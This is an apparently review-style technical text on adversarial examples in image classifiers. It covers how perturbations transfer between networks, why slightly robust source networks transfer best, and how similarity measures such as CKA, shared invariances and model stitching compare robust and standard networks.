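Hwang, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Similarity of Neural Architectures using Adversarial Attack Transferability*, used transfer to measure how similar two networks are. They take the images that both networks classify correctly, attack each network, and record how often its perturbed images fool the other. The similarity score is the logarithm of the average of the two percentages. If 30% of network A's perturbed images fool B and 50% of B's fool A, the score is log 40, or about 3.7. The maximum is log 100, or about 4.6. Among 69 ImageNet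 classifiers, the basic type of architecture, such as convolutional or transformer, affected the score most. The score assumes that an attack nearly always fools the network it targets, which Hwang and colleagues warn may not hold for adversarially trained networks.

Averaging the two directions of transfer between a pair of networks can hide a difference between them. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017) describes a thought experiment with two models that each see a separate part of the input and a third that sees all of it. A perturbation made for one of the first two has no effect on the other, but one made for the third should fool both. A network can therefore share features with two others that share none with each other.

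It also matters whether the attack is targeted. Suppose a perturbation makes the source network classify a photograph of a bus as an ostrich. If a second network also chooses ostrich from a thousand classes, the perturbation has probably added something that both networks treat as evidence for an ostrich. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, argue that such a result suggests the two networks rely on similar information and use it in the same way.

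When an untargeted perturbation fools a second network, it may have done so by damaging the image in a way unrelated to what misled the source network. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, warn that this can happen at 16/255, a common radius in transfer experiments. They recommend untargeted attacks at 4/255, where distortion is less of a problem, or targeted attacks at 16/255. Targeted attacks at 4/255 almost never transfer.

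If the second network is robust, it resists perturbations from every source, so a low transfer rate may reflect that resistance rather than a lack of shared features. Wang and colleagues correct for this by dividing the transfer success rate by the success rate of a direct attack on the same network. If 15% of transferred perturbations and 30% of direct ones succeed, the corrected value is 0.5.

### Sources of different robustness

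Springer and colleagues had already suggested in their work on entanglement that robust features are more universal than non-robust ones. In a first test, perturbations from robust networks fooled standard networks with other architectures more often than perturbations from a standard network did, although this advantage shrank when the robust networks were trained with larger radii.

The later, much larger study by Springer and colleagues used ten versions of a ResNet50 with $\ell_2$ training radii from 0 (a standard network) to 5. They chose 1,000 ImageNet images, one from each class, and gave each image a different wrong class as its target. For each version of the network, they computed targeted perturbations of up to 16/255 with TMDI-FGSM, a multi-step variant of the fast gradient sign method. They fed the perturbed images to twelve other networks, eight convolutional and four transformer-based.

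The training radii are all small compared with the attack. At a radius of 0.1, a perturbation spread evenly over an image of 224 by 224 pixels changes each value by about a fifteenth of one 8-bit step. A change of 16/255 in every value has an $\ell_2$ length of about 24.

These are the success rates for five of the second networks:

| Second network | Source radius 0 | Source radius 0.1 | Source radius 1 |
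|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 40.0% | 78.8% | 62.4% |
| ResNet50V2 | 15.3% | 64.5% | 59.5% |
| DenseNet121 | 77.9% | 84.0% | 67.0% |
| ViT | 3.9% | 33.4% | 36.0% |
| CLIP | 0.4% | 11.2% | 26.7% |

Perturbations from the standard ResNet50 almost never transferred to ViT, a vision transformer, or to CLIP, which also uses a transformer here. CLIP learned to match images with short descriptions, and it classifies an image by choosing the class name that fits best. A little adversarial training of the ResNet50 made transfer about nine times as frequent to ViT and about 28 times as frequent to CLIP, even though CLIP was not trained on ImageNet labels. The CLIP result is an exception to the generally poor transfer between training objectives that *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* reports.

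Attacks on the convolutional networks succeeded most often when the source network was trained at a radius of about 0.1, while for the transformers the peak came at a larger radius. Success continued to fall beyond a radius of 1. Untargeted attacks require the networks to have less in common, which may be why those of Benz and colleagues still succeeded 97% of the time on average with a source trained at a radius of 3.

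The position of the peak depends partly on the attack. The table shows results for the most effective of three loss functions that Springer and colleagues tried. With cross-entropy, the usual training loss, attacks succeeded more often with a source radius of 1 than with 0.1 on eight of ten second networks. On VGG16, the success rate was 59.4% at 0.1 and 69.3% at 1. So 0.1 is not necessarily the radius at which a network's features are most widely shared.

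The peak also depends on the second network being a standard one. Springer and colleagues tried the same perturbations on networks with a training radius of 3. Perturbations from the standard source network did not transfer, although they were much larger than that radius. Transfer success rose substantially with the robustness of the source.

Springer and colleagues explain the fall at larger radii by suggesting that a very robust source may no longer respond to many of the non-robust features that standard networks use, so an attack on it need not change them. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, slightly robust sources also worked best, but the effect was weaker.

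### Matching representations instead of classes

Two networks might agree on "ostrich" because they share just one or two easily changed features. To find out whether they share more, Springer and colleagues ran a second test with ten target images and 990 starting images, all from different classes. They perturbed each starting image by up to 16/255 to bring the source network's representation of it as close as possible to that of each target. This resembles making an inverted image, except that the limit keeps the result close to the starting image.

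They fed all 9,900 perturbed images to the other networks and computed the cosine similarity between each network's representations of the perturbed image and the target.

| Second network | Source radius 0 | Highest value (source radius) | Source radius 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 0.333 | 0.528 (0.1) | 0.333 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.284 | 0.510 (0.5) | 0.321 |
| DenseNet121 | 0.672 | 0.726 (0.1) | 0.584 |
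| ViT | 0.066 | 0.206 (0.25 and 0.5) | 0.086 |
| CLIP | 0.529 | 0.613 (1) | 0.566 |

Springer and colleagues conclude that standard networks have few features in common, apart from some pairs such as the standard ResNet50 and DenseNet121, but that slightly robust networks share features with every standard network in the experiment. Both can be true because a slightly robust network could share some features with one standard network and different ones with another, as in the thought experiment with three models.

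In the workshop paper *Uncovering Universal Features*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) call these shared features universal and hypothesize that they overlap with the features of all other networks trained on the same dataset. If so, researchers could learn something about every standard network by studying one slightly robust network.

The similarities are hard to interpret because the comparison has no baseline for unperturbed images. Representations of unrelated images can have a fairly high cosine similarity, for example if all their values are positive. This probably accounts for most of the standard source's score of 0.529 on CLIP, since its targeted attacks on CLIP succeeded only 0.4% of the time. Changes along a row are therefore comparable, but scores for different second networks are not.

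The DenseNet121 row shows some transfer from the standard source. If the perturbations from the most robust source did not push the representations away from their targets, the baseline for DenseNet121 is at most 0.584, so at least 0.088 of the standard source's score of 0.672 is a real effect. For VGG16, the standard source did no better than the most robust one, so it may have had little or no effect.

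The scores could also fall at large radii because a change of 16/255 can move a more robust source's representation less. Some perturbed images may therefore not have matched their targets well even in the source. The scores were measured only on the second networks, so they cannot separate this effect from a real loss of shared features.

The evidence for universality is strongest for convolutional networks. ViT's best score is three times its lowest but only 0.206, so most of its representation did not match the source's. LeViT and CCT, the other two transformers, reached at most 0.176 and 0.248. The source networks were also all ResNet50s, because Springer and colleagues used existing robust networks to avoid the cost of training new ones. Networks with a different architecture might learn different features when trained to be slightly robust.

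On CIFAR-10, the gains were small for VGG16 and CLIP but larger for ViT. VGG16's score rose from 0.736 with the standard source to at most 0.749, CLIP's from 0.768 to 0.773, and ViT's from 0.269 to 0.375. The convolutional second networks had all started from ImageNet weights, which may have affected which features they shared.

The conclusion about standard networks seems to conflict with that of Ilyas and colleagues, who explain transfer by shared non-robust features that networks learn from the data, but the results allow a position between the two. A standard ResNet50 transferred the target class to VGG16 40.0% of the time and to DenseNet121 77.9% of the time, compared with about 0.1% by chance. The networks must therefore share some fragile features, even if these make up a small part of their representations.

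### Smoothness and gradient similarity

Slightly robust sources might also transfer well because attacks can use their gradients more easily. *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2023) explains the peak by the smoothness of the source and the similarity between its gradients and those of the second network.

For a small perturbation $\delta$, a network's loss is approximately

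$$L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + \nabla_x L(x)^\top \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H \delta.$$

The Hessian matrix $H$ describes how the gradient changes as the image changes. Zhang and colleagues measure smoothness by the largest eigenvalue of $H$, averaged over images. A small value means the gradient changes little near an image. Gradient similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two networks' gradients at the same image.

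An attack on a smooth source network can move a long way in one direction. If the second network's gradient points in a similar direction, the perturbation raises that network's loss too.

Adversarial training makes a network smoother. Suppose an image lies at a local minimum of the loss, so the gradient there is zero. If $\sigma$ is the largest eigenvalue of $H$, the worst perturbation within a radius $\epsilon$ raises the loss by about

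$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma\,\epsilon^2.$$

For example, the increase is 1 when $\sigma = 8$ and the radius is 0.5. Adversarial training lowers the loss after the worst perturbation, so it penalizes a large $\sigma$. Real training images may not lie exactly at a minimum, but the measurements are consistent with the argument.

Zhang and colleagues trained ResNet18 networks on CIFAR-10 and ResNet50 networks on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, at a range of radii. As the radius grew, the networks' smoothness rose quickly and then leveled off, while their gradients became steadily less similar to those of standard networks. Transfer improves at small radii, where the gain in smoothness outweighs the small loss of similarity, and gets worse at large radii, where similarity keeps falling but smoothness hardly improves.

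Attacks on three commercial image-recognition services also became more successful and then less successful as the source network's training radius increased. In untargeted attacks at 8/255 on Baidu's service, the success rate was 30.0% with a standard source network, 38.2% with a training radius of 1 and 22.2% with a radius of 5.

They also prove a lower bound on the chance of transfer that rises with smoothness and gradient similarity. The bound uses the lowest gradient similarity on any image, so it is probably too loose to predict actual success rates. A comparison of many kinds of source provides better evidence. For each second network and attack size, smoothness and gradient similarity together accounted for 69% to 92% of the variation in untargeted and targeted success among the sources.

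If smoothness matters, other ways of making a network smoother should also help. Zhang and colleagues tried sharpness-aware minimization and a Jacobian penalty, which discourages large changes in the class scores when the image changes slightly. These are the success rates of targeted attacks on a standard VGG16 at 8/255:

| Training of the source | CIFAR-10 | ImageNette |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 32.7% | 10.4% |
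| Label smoothing | 9.0% | 1.6% |
| Adversarial | 52.4% | 22.5% |
| Jacobian penalty | 69.6% | 41.4% |
| Sharpness-aware | 65.7% | 28.1% |
| Sharpness-aware with Jacobian penalty | 77.6% | 50.0% |

Good transfer therefore does not require adversarial training, and the other methods did better at this attack size. Their advantage depends on the attack size. At 16/255, the radius that Springer and colleagues used, adversarial training reached 84.7% on ImageNette, the Jacobian penalty reached 82.5%, and the combination reached 88.7%.

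Smoothness alone is not enough for good transfer. Label smoothing, which trains a network to give every wrong class a small probability instead of zero, made the source networks smoother but their gradients much less similar to those of other networks, and transfer fell sharply. Zhang and colleagues argue that altering the training images or labels generally makes gradients less similar. They attribute the effect of adversarial training on similarity to perturbed images that lie off the manifold of natural images. Three methods that mask or mix training images also reduced transfer in most cases, but this does not show that off-manifold images cause the effect of adversarial training on similarity.

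Gubri and colleagues compared sharpness-aware minimization with the slightly robust ImageNet networks that Springer and colleagues had used. At a perturbation size of 4/255, adversarial examples from a slightly robust ResNet50 fooled ten other networks 49.7% of the time on average, compared with 17.8% for a standard source network. Training the source with sharpness-aware minimization over an unusually large neighborhood of the weights gave 48.8%, and a variant gave 53.1%. On CIFAR-10, sharpness-aware minimization did much better than slight adversarial training, with 85.5% compared with 62.5%.

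### Telling the two accounts apart

The two accounts explain the fall at large radii in nearly the same way. A network's gradient shows which changes to the image affect its answer. If a standard network relies on the texture of a dog's nose and a very robust one ignores it, their gradients will differ there. Falling gradient similarity may therefore be another sign that the networks share fewer features. The same reasoning also applies when the second network is robust, since Zhang and colleagues found that adversarially trained sources have gradients more like those of other adversarially trained networks.

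The accounts differ more over why transfer rises at small training radii. Springer and colleagues attribute the rise to greater overlap in features, but smoothness could improve transfer even if the source's features stayed the same. One measurement supports the smoothness explanation. On CIFAR-10, the gradient similarity between a ResNet18 and a standard VGG16 was 0.141 when the ResNet18 was standard and 0.139 when it had a training radius of 0.01. If a little robustness made the source's features more like those of the VGG16, one might expect the similarity to rise. But the gradients were taken at unmodified images, and they may mostly reflect details that matter little over the distance an attack covers.

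The feature account can explain much of the good transfer seen without adversarial training, though this transfer also seems to support the smoothness account. Srinivas and colleagues found that gradient penalties also make networks robust, so a source trained with a Jacobian penalty may itself be slightly robust. Sharpness-aware minimization raised the gradient similarity with the VGG16 from 0.141 to 0.196, so sources trained this way may share more with other networks. Crawford and colleagues' finding that this method protects a network against attacks on its own quirks also supports this.

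The representation test is the strongest evidence for shared features because it shows that transfer involves more than the predicted class. But it does not rule out smoothness as an explanation, since Springer and colleagues found their perturbations by following gradients through the source network, and a smoother source could also make those perturbations work better on other networks.

A better test would compare source networks that are equally smooth but use different features. Researchers could train one network on a robust dataset and another on relabeled adversarial examples, adjust a gradient penalty until both were equally smooth, and measure how well targeted attacks transfer from each to the same standard networks. A large difference would have to come from something other than smoothness, most likely the features. Researchers could also compare how networks represent ordinary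 photographs. This comparison involves no attack, so it does not depend on how easy a source's gradients are to follow.

### Robust sources in 36 designs

A larger study from December 2025 relies less on a single source design. In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) adversarially trained 36 convolutional and transformer networks on ImageNet with an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 2/255 and compared them with standard networks of the same designs.

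Awad and colleagues tested transfer from four small designs (DenseNet121, EfficientNet-B0, MobileNetV2 and ViT-Tiny) to eight larger ones, using a standard and a robust version of each design. They perturbed 2,000 images by up to 16/255 with the untargeted attack MIG and measured the larger networks' accuracy, with lower accuracy meaning better transfer.

| Second networks | Unmodified images | Perturbed with standard sources | Perturbed with robust sources |
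|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 78.3% | 32.9% | 26.6% |
| Robust | 64.3% | 48.1% | 13.2% |

Robust sources transferred better than standard ones to both standard and robust networks, but the difference was far larger when the second network was robust. Against standard networks, the robust version of a source transferred better in 27 of 32 pairings. Four of the five exceptions involved networks with related designs. For example, the standard DenseNet121 reduced the accuracy of the standard DenseNet201 to 8.5%, while the robust DenseNet121 reduced it to 12.0%. Standard networks can therefore share many fragile features if their designs are similar, which qualifies Springer and colleagues' conclusion that standard networks have little in common.

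The study cannot show a peak, because it used only one training radius. On an image of 224 by 224 pixels, a change of 2/255 in every value has an $\ell_2$ length of about 3. This rough comparison suggests that the robust sources were well past the peak that Springer and colleagues found, which would fit the sources' modest advantage against standard networks.

Untargeted attacks at 16/255 may also have distorted some of Awad and colleagues' images so much that they no longer showed their objects clearly. Gaziv and colleagues found that only slightly larger perturbations from robust networks changed what people saw. The size of the perturbations alone cannot explain the results, since perturbations from standard networks with the same limit left the robust networks at 48.1%. Wang and colleagues, who designed their tests to reduce the effect of distortion, also found that perturbations can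 transfer well between robust networks of different designs, but transfer was weak between a robust and a standard network even when both had the same design.

Awad and colleagues attribute the transfer to robust networks sharing features that are meaningful to people. They support this with maps of the pixels that most affected a network's answer. In a picture of an ostrich, the map for a robust DenseNet121 highlighted the head, body and legs, while the map for the standard version highlighted feather texture and patches of background. These maps are illustrative examples, and smoother gradients could also make them look clearer. Either shared features or smoother gradients could explain the transfer results, because the robust source networks probably had smoother gradients and also used more similar features.

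## Similarity of representations among robust networks

Robust networks could have a lot in common with each other even if they share little with standard networks. Springer and colleagues gave a reason to expect this. Many small details of a dog predict the label "dog", and each standard network may learn a different selection of them. Fewer patterns still predict the label under attack, so robust networks have fewer to learn. Two robust networks might still rely on different parts of the dog, however. Transfer experiments cannot settle the question, because smoother gradients also help attacks transfer. Researchers have therefore also compared how networks represent the same unattacked images.

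### Measures of similarity

The most widely used measure is centered kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*. It starts with a table of activations for each network, with one row per image and one column per unit. Call the two tables $R$ and $R'$, and subtract each column's mean. The linear version of CKA is then

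$$\mathrm{CKA}(R, R') = \frac{\lVert R'^\top R\rVert_F^2}{\lVert R^\top R\rVert_F\,\lVert R'^\top R'\rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The numerator measures how strongly the units of one network vary together with the units of the other, and the denominator scales the result to lie between 0 and 1. The score is 1 if the two sets of representations differ only by rotation, reflection, overall scale or a constant shift.

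For example, two networks might be given four pictures: a cat indoors, a cat outdoors, a dog indoors and a dog outdoors. The first network has an animal unit with activations (1, 1, −1, −1) and a background unit with activations (1, −1, 1, −1). The second network has only the animal unit. The numerator is 4² = 16 and the denominator is 5.66 × 4, so the CKA is 0.71. If the second network also had the background unit, the CKA would be 1.

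The score also depends on how many units carry the same information. Suppose one network has ten copies of the animal unit and one background unit, while another has one animal unit and ten copies of the background unit. Both distinguish the same things, but their CKA is only 0.20. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) includes a proof that duplication alone can reduce the score to zero. CKA can also miss differences that matter, because directions with little variation hardly affect it even if the classifier depends on them.

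Nearest-neighbor overlap compares two lists of the images closest to a given image, one list from each network and often ten images long. It is the number of images on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Prediction agreement is the share of images to which two networks give the same label.

### Why ordinary images can overstate similarity

*If You've Trained One You've Trained Them All* (Jones, Springer, Kenyon and Moore, 2022) argues that comparisons on ordinary photographs make networks look too similar. Jones illustrates the problem in *A Better Metric of Neural Network Similarity* (2022) with two imaginary networks, one that detects cat ears and one that detects cat tails. Most pictures that show a cat's tail also show its ears, so the two networks respond to nearly the same images. If ten of 20 pictures show cats, and the ear detector responds to all ten and the tail detector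 to nine of them, the CKA is 0.82, even though the networks rely on different parts of the animal.

Inverted images can separate the two features. If a researcher alters a picture of a toucan until the tail network represents it like a cat, the result should be a toucan with a cat's tail but no cat ears, so the ear network has nothing to respond to. Jones and colleagues always chose starting and target images from different classes so that features of the target class could not be present by accident. They then computed CKA on the inverted images.

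Across pairs of nine architectures trained on ImageNet, the mean CKA was 0.67 on ordinary images and much lower on inverted ones, but similarity on inverted images increased with robustness. Jones and colleagues therefore proposed a "modified universality hypothesis", that networks trained on a task learn similar features under a sufficiently strong constraint, such as adversarial training, whatever their architecture or starting weights. The original hypothesis did not require such a constraint.

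Jones also reports that as a network became more robust, it became more similar to every other network, including standard ones, and suggests that studying one robust network could reveal something about all networks. Targeted transfer to standard networks, however, peaks at a small training radius. The two tests are not equivalent, because transfer attacks, unlike inversion, limit the change to an image.

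The choice of images matters when comparing representations. Kornblith and colleagues found that networks with and without batch normalization had similar representations, as measured by CKA on ordinary CIFAR-10 images. Yet Benz and colleagues found that such networks differ in how much they rely on non-robust features.

### Shared invariances

Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2022) independently developed a similar test in *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances*. An invariance of a network is a change to an image that leaves the network's representation the same. To test whether a second network shares the first network's invariances, they alter random noise for each image until the first network represents the noise and the image almost identically. They then compute CKA between the second network's representations of the original images and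 its representations of the altered noise. The average score over repeated trials is called STIR.

Jones and colleagues treat two slightly different methods as the same measure. They compare two networks' representations of the inverted images, while Nanda and colleagues compare one network's representations of two sets of images.

The score can depend on which network creates the counterparts. A network that gives every image the same representation has all the invariances of any other network, but the other network may not have all of its invariances. Ordinary CKA gives the same score whichever network comes first, so it cannot measure this difference.

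Nanda and colleagues tested pairs of ResNet18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 from different starting weights. The last column below gives the share of counterparts that both networks gave the same label.

| Network that created the counterparts | Network tested | CKA, ordinary images | STIR | Same label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Another standard | 0.967 | 0.56–0.61 | 35–52% |
| Robust | Another robust | 0.937 | 0.93–0.94 | 89–90% |
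| Robust | Standard | 0.536 | 0.51 | 56% |
| Standard | Robust | 0.536 | 0.41 | 14% |

On ordinary images, the two standard networks looked slightly more alike than the two robust ones, but on the counterparts, the robust two looked much more alike. This is strong evidence that these two robust networks ignored many of the same changes, while the standard networks mostly did not.

Alternatively, images made with a robust network may look more like their targets, so that any competent network would recognize them. This probably contributes, but a standard network gave the robust network's label to only 56% of such images, compared with about 90% for a second robust network. The bottom two rows also fit the finding by Jones and colleagues that a standard network responds to some of what a robust network measures, while a robust network responds to little of what a standard network measures.

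The high scores apply only to typical counterparts. In a harder version of the test, Nanda and colleagues searched for counterparts that the first network represented like the original but the second represented as differently as possible. The score fell to 0.10 or less for every pair, including the two robust networks. Even when two robust networks have the same design, then, one can represent some images like the original photograph while the other represents them differently.

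### Layers, types of attack and stitching

Cianfarani, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Robust Learning through the Lens of Representation Similarities*, used CKA to compare all the layers of networks trained on CIFAR-10 and two ten-class subsets of ImageNet. Robust and standard networks of the same design had very dissimilar representations. But within a single robust network, layers far apart were unusually similar, especially with a large training radius. Cianfarani and colleagues interpret this as a lack of specialization among the layers.

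They also compared networks trained against different kinds of perturbation. CKA between a network trained against $\ell_2$ perturbations and one trained against $\ell_\infty$ perturbations was nearly as high as between two networks trained against the same kind. Networks trained to resist artificial snow were less similar to the $\ell_\infty$ networks. They were most similar to networks trained against Gabor noise, a pattern of overlaid stripes, even though snow and stripes look different. Robust networks may thus converge somewhat across related kinds of attack, but these results are not evidence that all kinds of robustness rely on the same features. These comparisons used CKA without inverted images, so features that occur together may have raised the scores.

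Model stitching tests whether one network can use another's representation. Researchers connect the early layers of one network to the later layers of another through a simple layer, and train only that layer. *On the Functional Similarity of Robust and Non-Robust Neural Representations* (Balogh and Jelasity, 2023) applied this method to ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10.

Two robust networks joined by an adversarially trained connecting layer kept both their clean accuracy and their robust accuracy. Joining a robust network to a standard one also preserved clean accuracy, but the combination generally had no meaningful robustness. The main exception was when the standard network supplied only the last few layers.

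Balogh and Jelasity think the last layers are easy to stitch together because representations there already form clusters by class. Even networks trained on different tasks could be stitched together near the output. This is a concern for the other comparisons too, since many use the representation layer, where two networks might look similar just because both separate cats from dogs.

Class clusters probably do not explain all the similarity. For standard networks on CIFAR-10, Kornblith and colleagues found that CKA computed within single classes was similar to CKA over all images. Qian and colleagues compared responses to images within each category and also found that robust networks closely resemble one another.

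Successful stitching also does not prove that two networks use the same features. Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, point out that networks trained to rely on different cues can still be compatible, since the connecting layer can learn to map one network's features for ears to another's features for tails. They trained the connecting layer on images that the first network represents similarly to ordinary photographs. With this change, they found robust and standard networks to be less similar than earlier stitching experiments had suggested.

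### The 2025 re-test

In *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*, Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich (2025) tested the modified universality hypothesis more broadly. They noted that the original evidence came only from ImageNet, relied heavily on CKA and focused on representations instead of predictions.

The experiments covered seven convolutional designs on ImageNet, with $\ell_2$ training radii from 0 to 3. They also included four of these designs on ImageNet100, a 100-class subset, and seven similar designs on CIFAR-10 with radii up to 1. Each comparison involved two networks with the same training data and radius. The similarity measures were CKA, nearest-neighbor overlap, Procrustes similarity, which rotates one set of representations to fit the other as closely as possible, and a measure that compares the topology of the two sets.

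Robust networks did not converge in every respect. Their predictions on ordinary images agreed less, on average, as the training radius grew. Their full lists of class probabilities did not converge either, and the similarity of these lists varied more from pair to pair.

On inverted images, agreement rose with robustness on both ImageNet and CIFAR-10, though it was still far from complete even among the most robust networks. This can be true even though robust networks agree less on ordinary images, because ordinary images contain many cues at once. A network that recognizes cats by their ears and one that recognizes them by their tails agree on an ordinary cat but not on a toucan with a cat's tail. Standard networks can therefore agree on ordinary images while using different features, and lower agreement among robust networks does not show that their features have diverged.

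For ordinary images, the relationship between robustness and the similarity of representations depended on the dataset. On ImageNet, similarity increased with robustness by all four measures, so the finding of Jones and colleagues was not specific to CKA. On ImageNet100 and CIFAR-10, only nearest-neighbor overlap correlated with robustness to a statistically significant degree. Similarity scores were high at every radius on ImageNet100 but not on CIFAR-10. For inverted images, similarity increased with robustness on all three datasets.

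The failure on CIFAR-10 is hard to interpret because the networks differed much in quality. Standard networks ranged from 81.5% to 94.2% clean accuracy, and networks with a training radius of 1 ranged from 57.5% to 86.1%. Poor training could have kept some from converging. This explanation is weaker for ImageNet100, where clean accuracy varied less, from 66.5% to 76.3% at a radius of 3. But four designs give only six pairs at each radius, and scores that start high cannot rise much.

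Research on network size also suggests caution about relying on CKA alone. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) re-examines the hypothesis that networks' representations become more similar as the networks grow. According to *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026), calibrating the similarity measures largely removes the increase in CKA, but nearest-neighbor overlap still increases. Size and robustness are different, so the same calibration might not change the results for robust networks. Still, the trend in nearest-neighbor overlap on all three datasets may be better evidence of convergence than the trend in CKA on ImageNet.

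The hypothesis covers any architecture, but the re-test used only convolutional networks, and those for each dataset had nearly the same training settings. Vision transformers would be a harder test of the hypothesis.

### Similar representations with different predictions

Klabunde and colleagues first checked whether a few dissimilar representations caused the disagreements. For the ImageNet networks with a training radius of 3, they separated the images on which two networks agreed from those on which the networks disagreed. Representations were more similar on the images with disagreement, according to CKA and the other two global measures. Nearest-neighbor overlap was slightly lower on those images, but the medians differed by less than one neighbor out of ten.

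That left the final layer, which turns the representation into class scores. None of the four measures takes this layer into account. Suppose two networks both represent a picture of a dog as (0.50, 0.45). One uses these numbers as its scores for "wolf" and "husky", so it chooses "wolf". The other multiplies the second number by 1.2, which gives scores of 0.50 and 0.54, so it chooses "husky". On a clearer picture, represented as (0.9, 0.1), both networks choose "wolf". Small differences in the final layer thus matter most for images close to the boundary between classes, and ImageNet has many similar classes, including over a hundred breeds of dog.

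*Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) also shows that two deep linear networks, whose layers compute only weighted sums, can have similar hidden representations but compute different functions, or compute the same function with different hidden representations. A small difference in representations may barely affect CKA but can still change a prediction if the final layer gives it a large weight.

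To test whether the final layer was responsible, Klabunde and colleagues replaced it in the robust ImageNet networks with a new one, trained on the standard training images for 30 passes while the rest of each network stayed frozen. Agreement rose above that of the original robust networks and even that of standard networks, except in pairs that included the ResNet-18, whose new final layer performed poorly.

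The frozen representations therefore shared enough information to support much more consistent predictions. Klabunde and colleagues suggest that the original final layers differ because a network's early layers settle first during training, so the final layer receives stable inputs only late and may not have enough time to converge. They did not track the layers during training to check this.

The networks also lost some clean accuracy and robustness with the new layers. Part of the gain in agreement may come from replacing a layer trained to resist attacks with one trained only on unmodified images. In a related result, Balogh and Jelasity inserted a connecting layer into a single robust network and trained it without attacks, which raised clean accuracy and greatly reduced robustness. Klabunde and colleagues retrained the final layer of robust networks only, so it is also unclear whether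 standard networks would have gained as much agreement.

### Whether lower accuracy explains the fall in agreement

Robust networks make more mistakes, and two networks can be wrong in different ways. Lower accuracy could therefore reduce agreement even if the networks' features became more alike. The least and most accurate of the seven ImageNet designs show how large the effect might be:

| | Radius 0 | Radius 3 |
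|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of ResNet-18 | 69.8% | 53.1% |
| Accuracy of Wide ResNet-50-4 | 77.9% | 69.7% |
| Highest possible agreement | 91.9% | 83.4% |
| Both correct, if their errors are independent | 54.4% | 37.0% |

The highest possible agreement between two networks is 100% minus the difference in their accuracy, because they cannot agree on an image that only one of them gets right. Klabunde and colleagues found that agreement was well below this limit, so the robust networks could have agreed more often despite their lower accuracy.

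This shows that agreement did not have to fall with accuracy, but lower accuracy may still have contributed. If the two networks' errors were independent, the share of images that both classify correctly would fall by 17 percentage points as the radius increases from 0 to 3. The networks would rarely agree on a wrong label, since each image has 999 of them. Real networks' errors are not independent, but agreement should still fall somewhat unless their errors overlap more as the networks become more robust.

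Klabunde and colleagues also report that agreement rose relative to the range between its lowest and highest possible values. They put little weight on this rise because the lowest value assumes an unlikely case, in which two networks correctly classify as few of the same images as possible and never make the same mistake. Still, the rise makes the fall in raw agreement weak evidence that robust networks have become less alike.

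Retraining the final layer provides better evidence that accuracy does not fully explain how often the networks agree. The retrained networks were less accurate than the original robust ones but agreed more often, so the original final layers must have caused some disagreements that were not due to lower accuracy.

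## Robust features under other training objectives

Nearly all the networks compared so far learned from class labels, so they may share robust features only because they had the same task. Networks can also learn from unlabeled images. In contrastive learning, a network learns to represent two altered views of one image, such as two crops, more similarly than views of different images. In masked image modeling, it learns to fill in hidden patches of an image. A diffusion model learns to remove random noise from images.

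*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li et al., 2023) argues that a real feature should help under several training objectives. It concludes that robust features meet this standard, while non-robust features are shortcuts that mostly help with a single objective.

### Usefulness across objectives

Li, Wang and colleagues define a feature as a filter $g$ that turns one image into another, instead of a function that returns a number. In practice, they compare the robust and non-robust datasets devised by Ilyas and colleagues, which are two filtered versions of a training set. They train a network on the filtered images with each objective $T$, freeze it, and train a linear classifier on its outputs using the labels. The classifier's test accuracy, $U(g,T)$, measures how useful the feature is under that objective.

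Some objectives give lower accuracy than others even with ordinary images, so the researchers divide by $U(T)$, the accuracy after training on unfiltered images. The score across objectives is the worst of these ratios:

$$\min_T \frac{U(g,T)}{U(T)}.$$

For example, if contrastive learning gives 60% accuracy with the robust dataset and 75% with ordinary images, the relative score is 0.8. A feature that scores 0.9 under three objectives and 0.3 under the fourth gets 0.3 overall.

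The experiments covered contrastive learning (SimCLR), masked modeling (MAE), diffusion (DDPM) and ordinary classification. They used CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes.

| Dataset and features | Classification | Contrastive | Masked | Diffusion | Reported worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, robust | 0.880 | 0.791 | 0.896 | 0.831 | 0.791 |
| CIFAR-10, non-robust | 0.914 | 0.433 | 0.307 | 0.512 | 0.307 |
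| Tiny-ImageNet, robust | 0.880 | 0.775 | 0.691 | 0.861 | 0.672 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, non-robust | 0.645 | 0.074 | 0.134 | 0.141 | 0.134 |

The reported worst scores for Tiny-ImageNet do not match the lowest individual scores, which are 0.691 and 0.074. The discrepancy does not affect the conclusion, since the robust dataset does much better under all three label-free objectives. On CIFAR-10, the non-robust dataset is slightly better for classification, so a comparison based on classification alone would miss the robust dataset's advantage.

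### Why the non-robust dataset scores low

The robust dataset is easier than the non-robust dataset for networks trained without labels. Its pictures look like their labels, so a network that encodes the visible content of images will do well. In the non-robust dataset, a picture of a truck labeled "dog" differs from the original photograph by an $\ell_2$ distance of at most 0.5. The linear classifier can learn to recognize dogs from such pictures only if the frozen network encodes this small change.

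A network trained without labels gains little from using faint patterns. In masked modeling, the loss is the squared error in the restored pixels. A change of length 0.5, spread over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, adds only about 0.00008 to the average squared error, so ignoring it barely raises the loss. In contrastive learning, the visible truck is usually enough to match two views of the same picture. The low scores therefore show that these objectives do not train a network to use faint patterns planted by an attack on a classifier. They are weaker evidence about the non-robust features already present in ordinary photographs.

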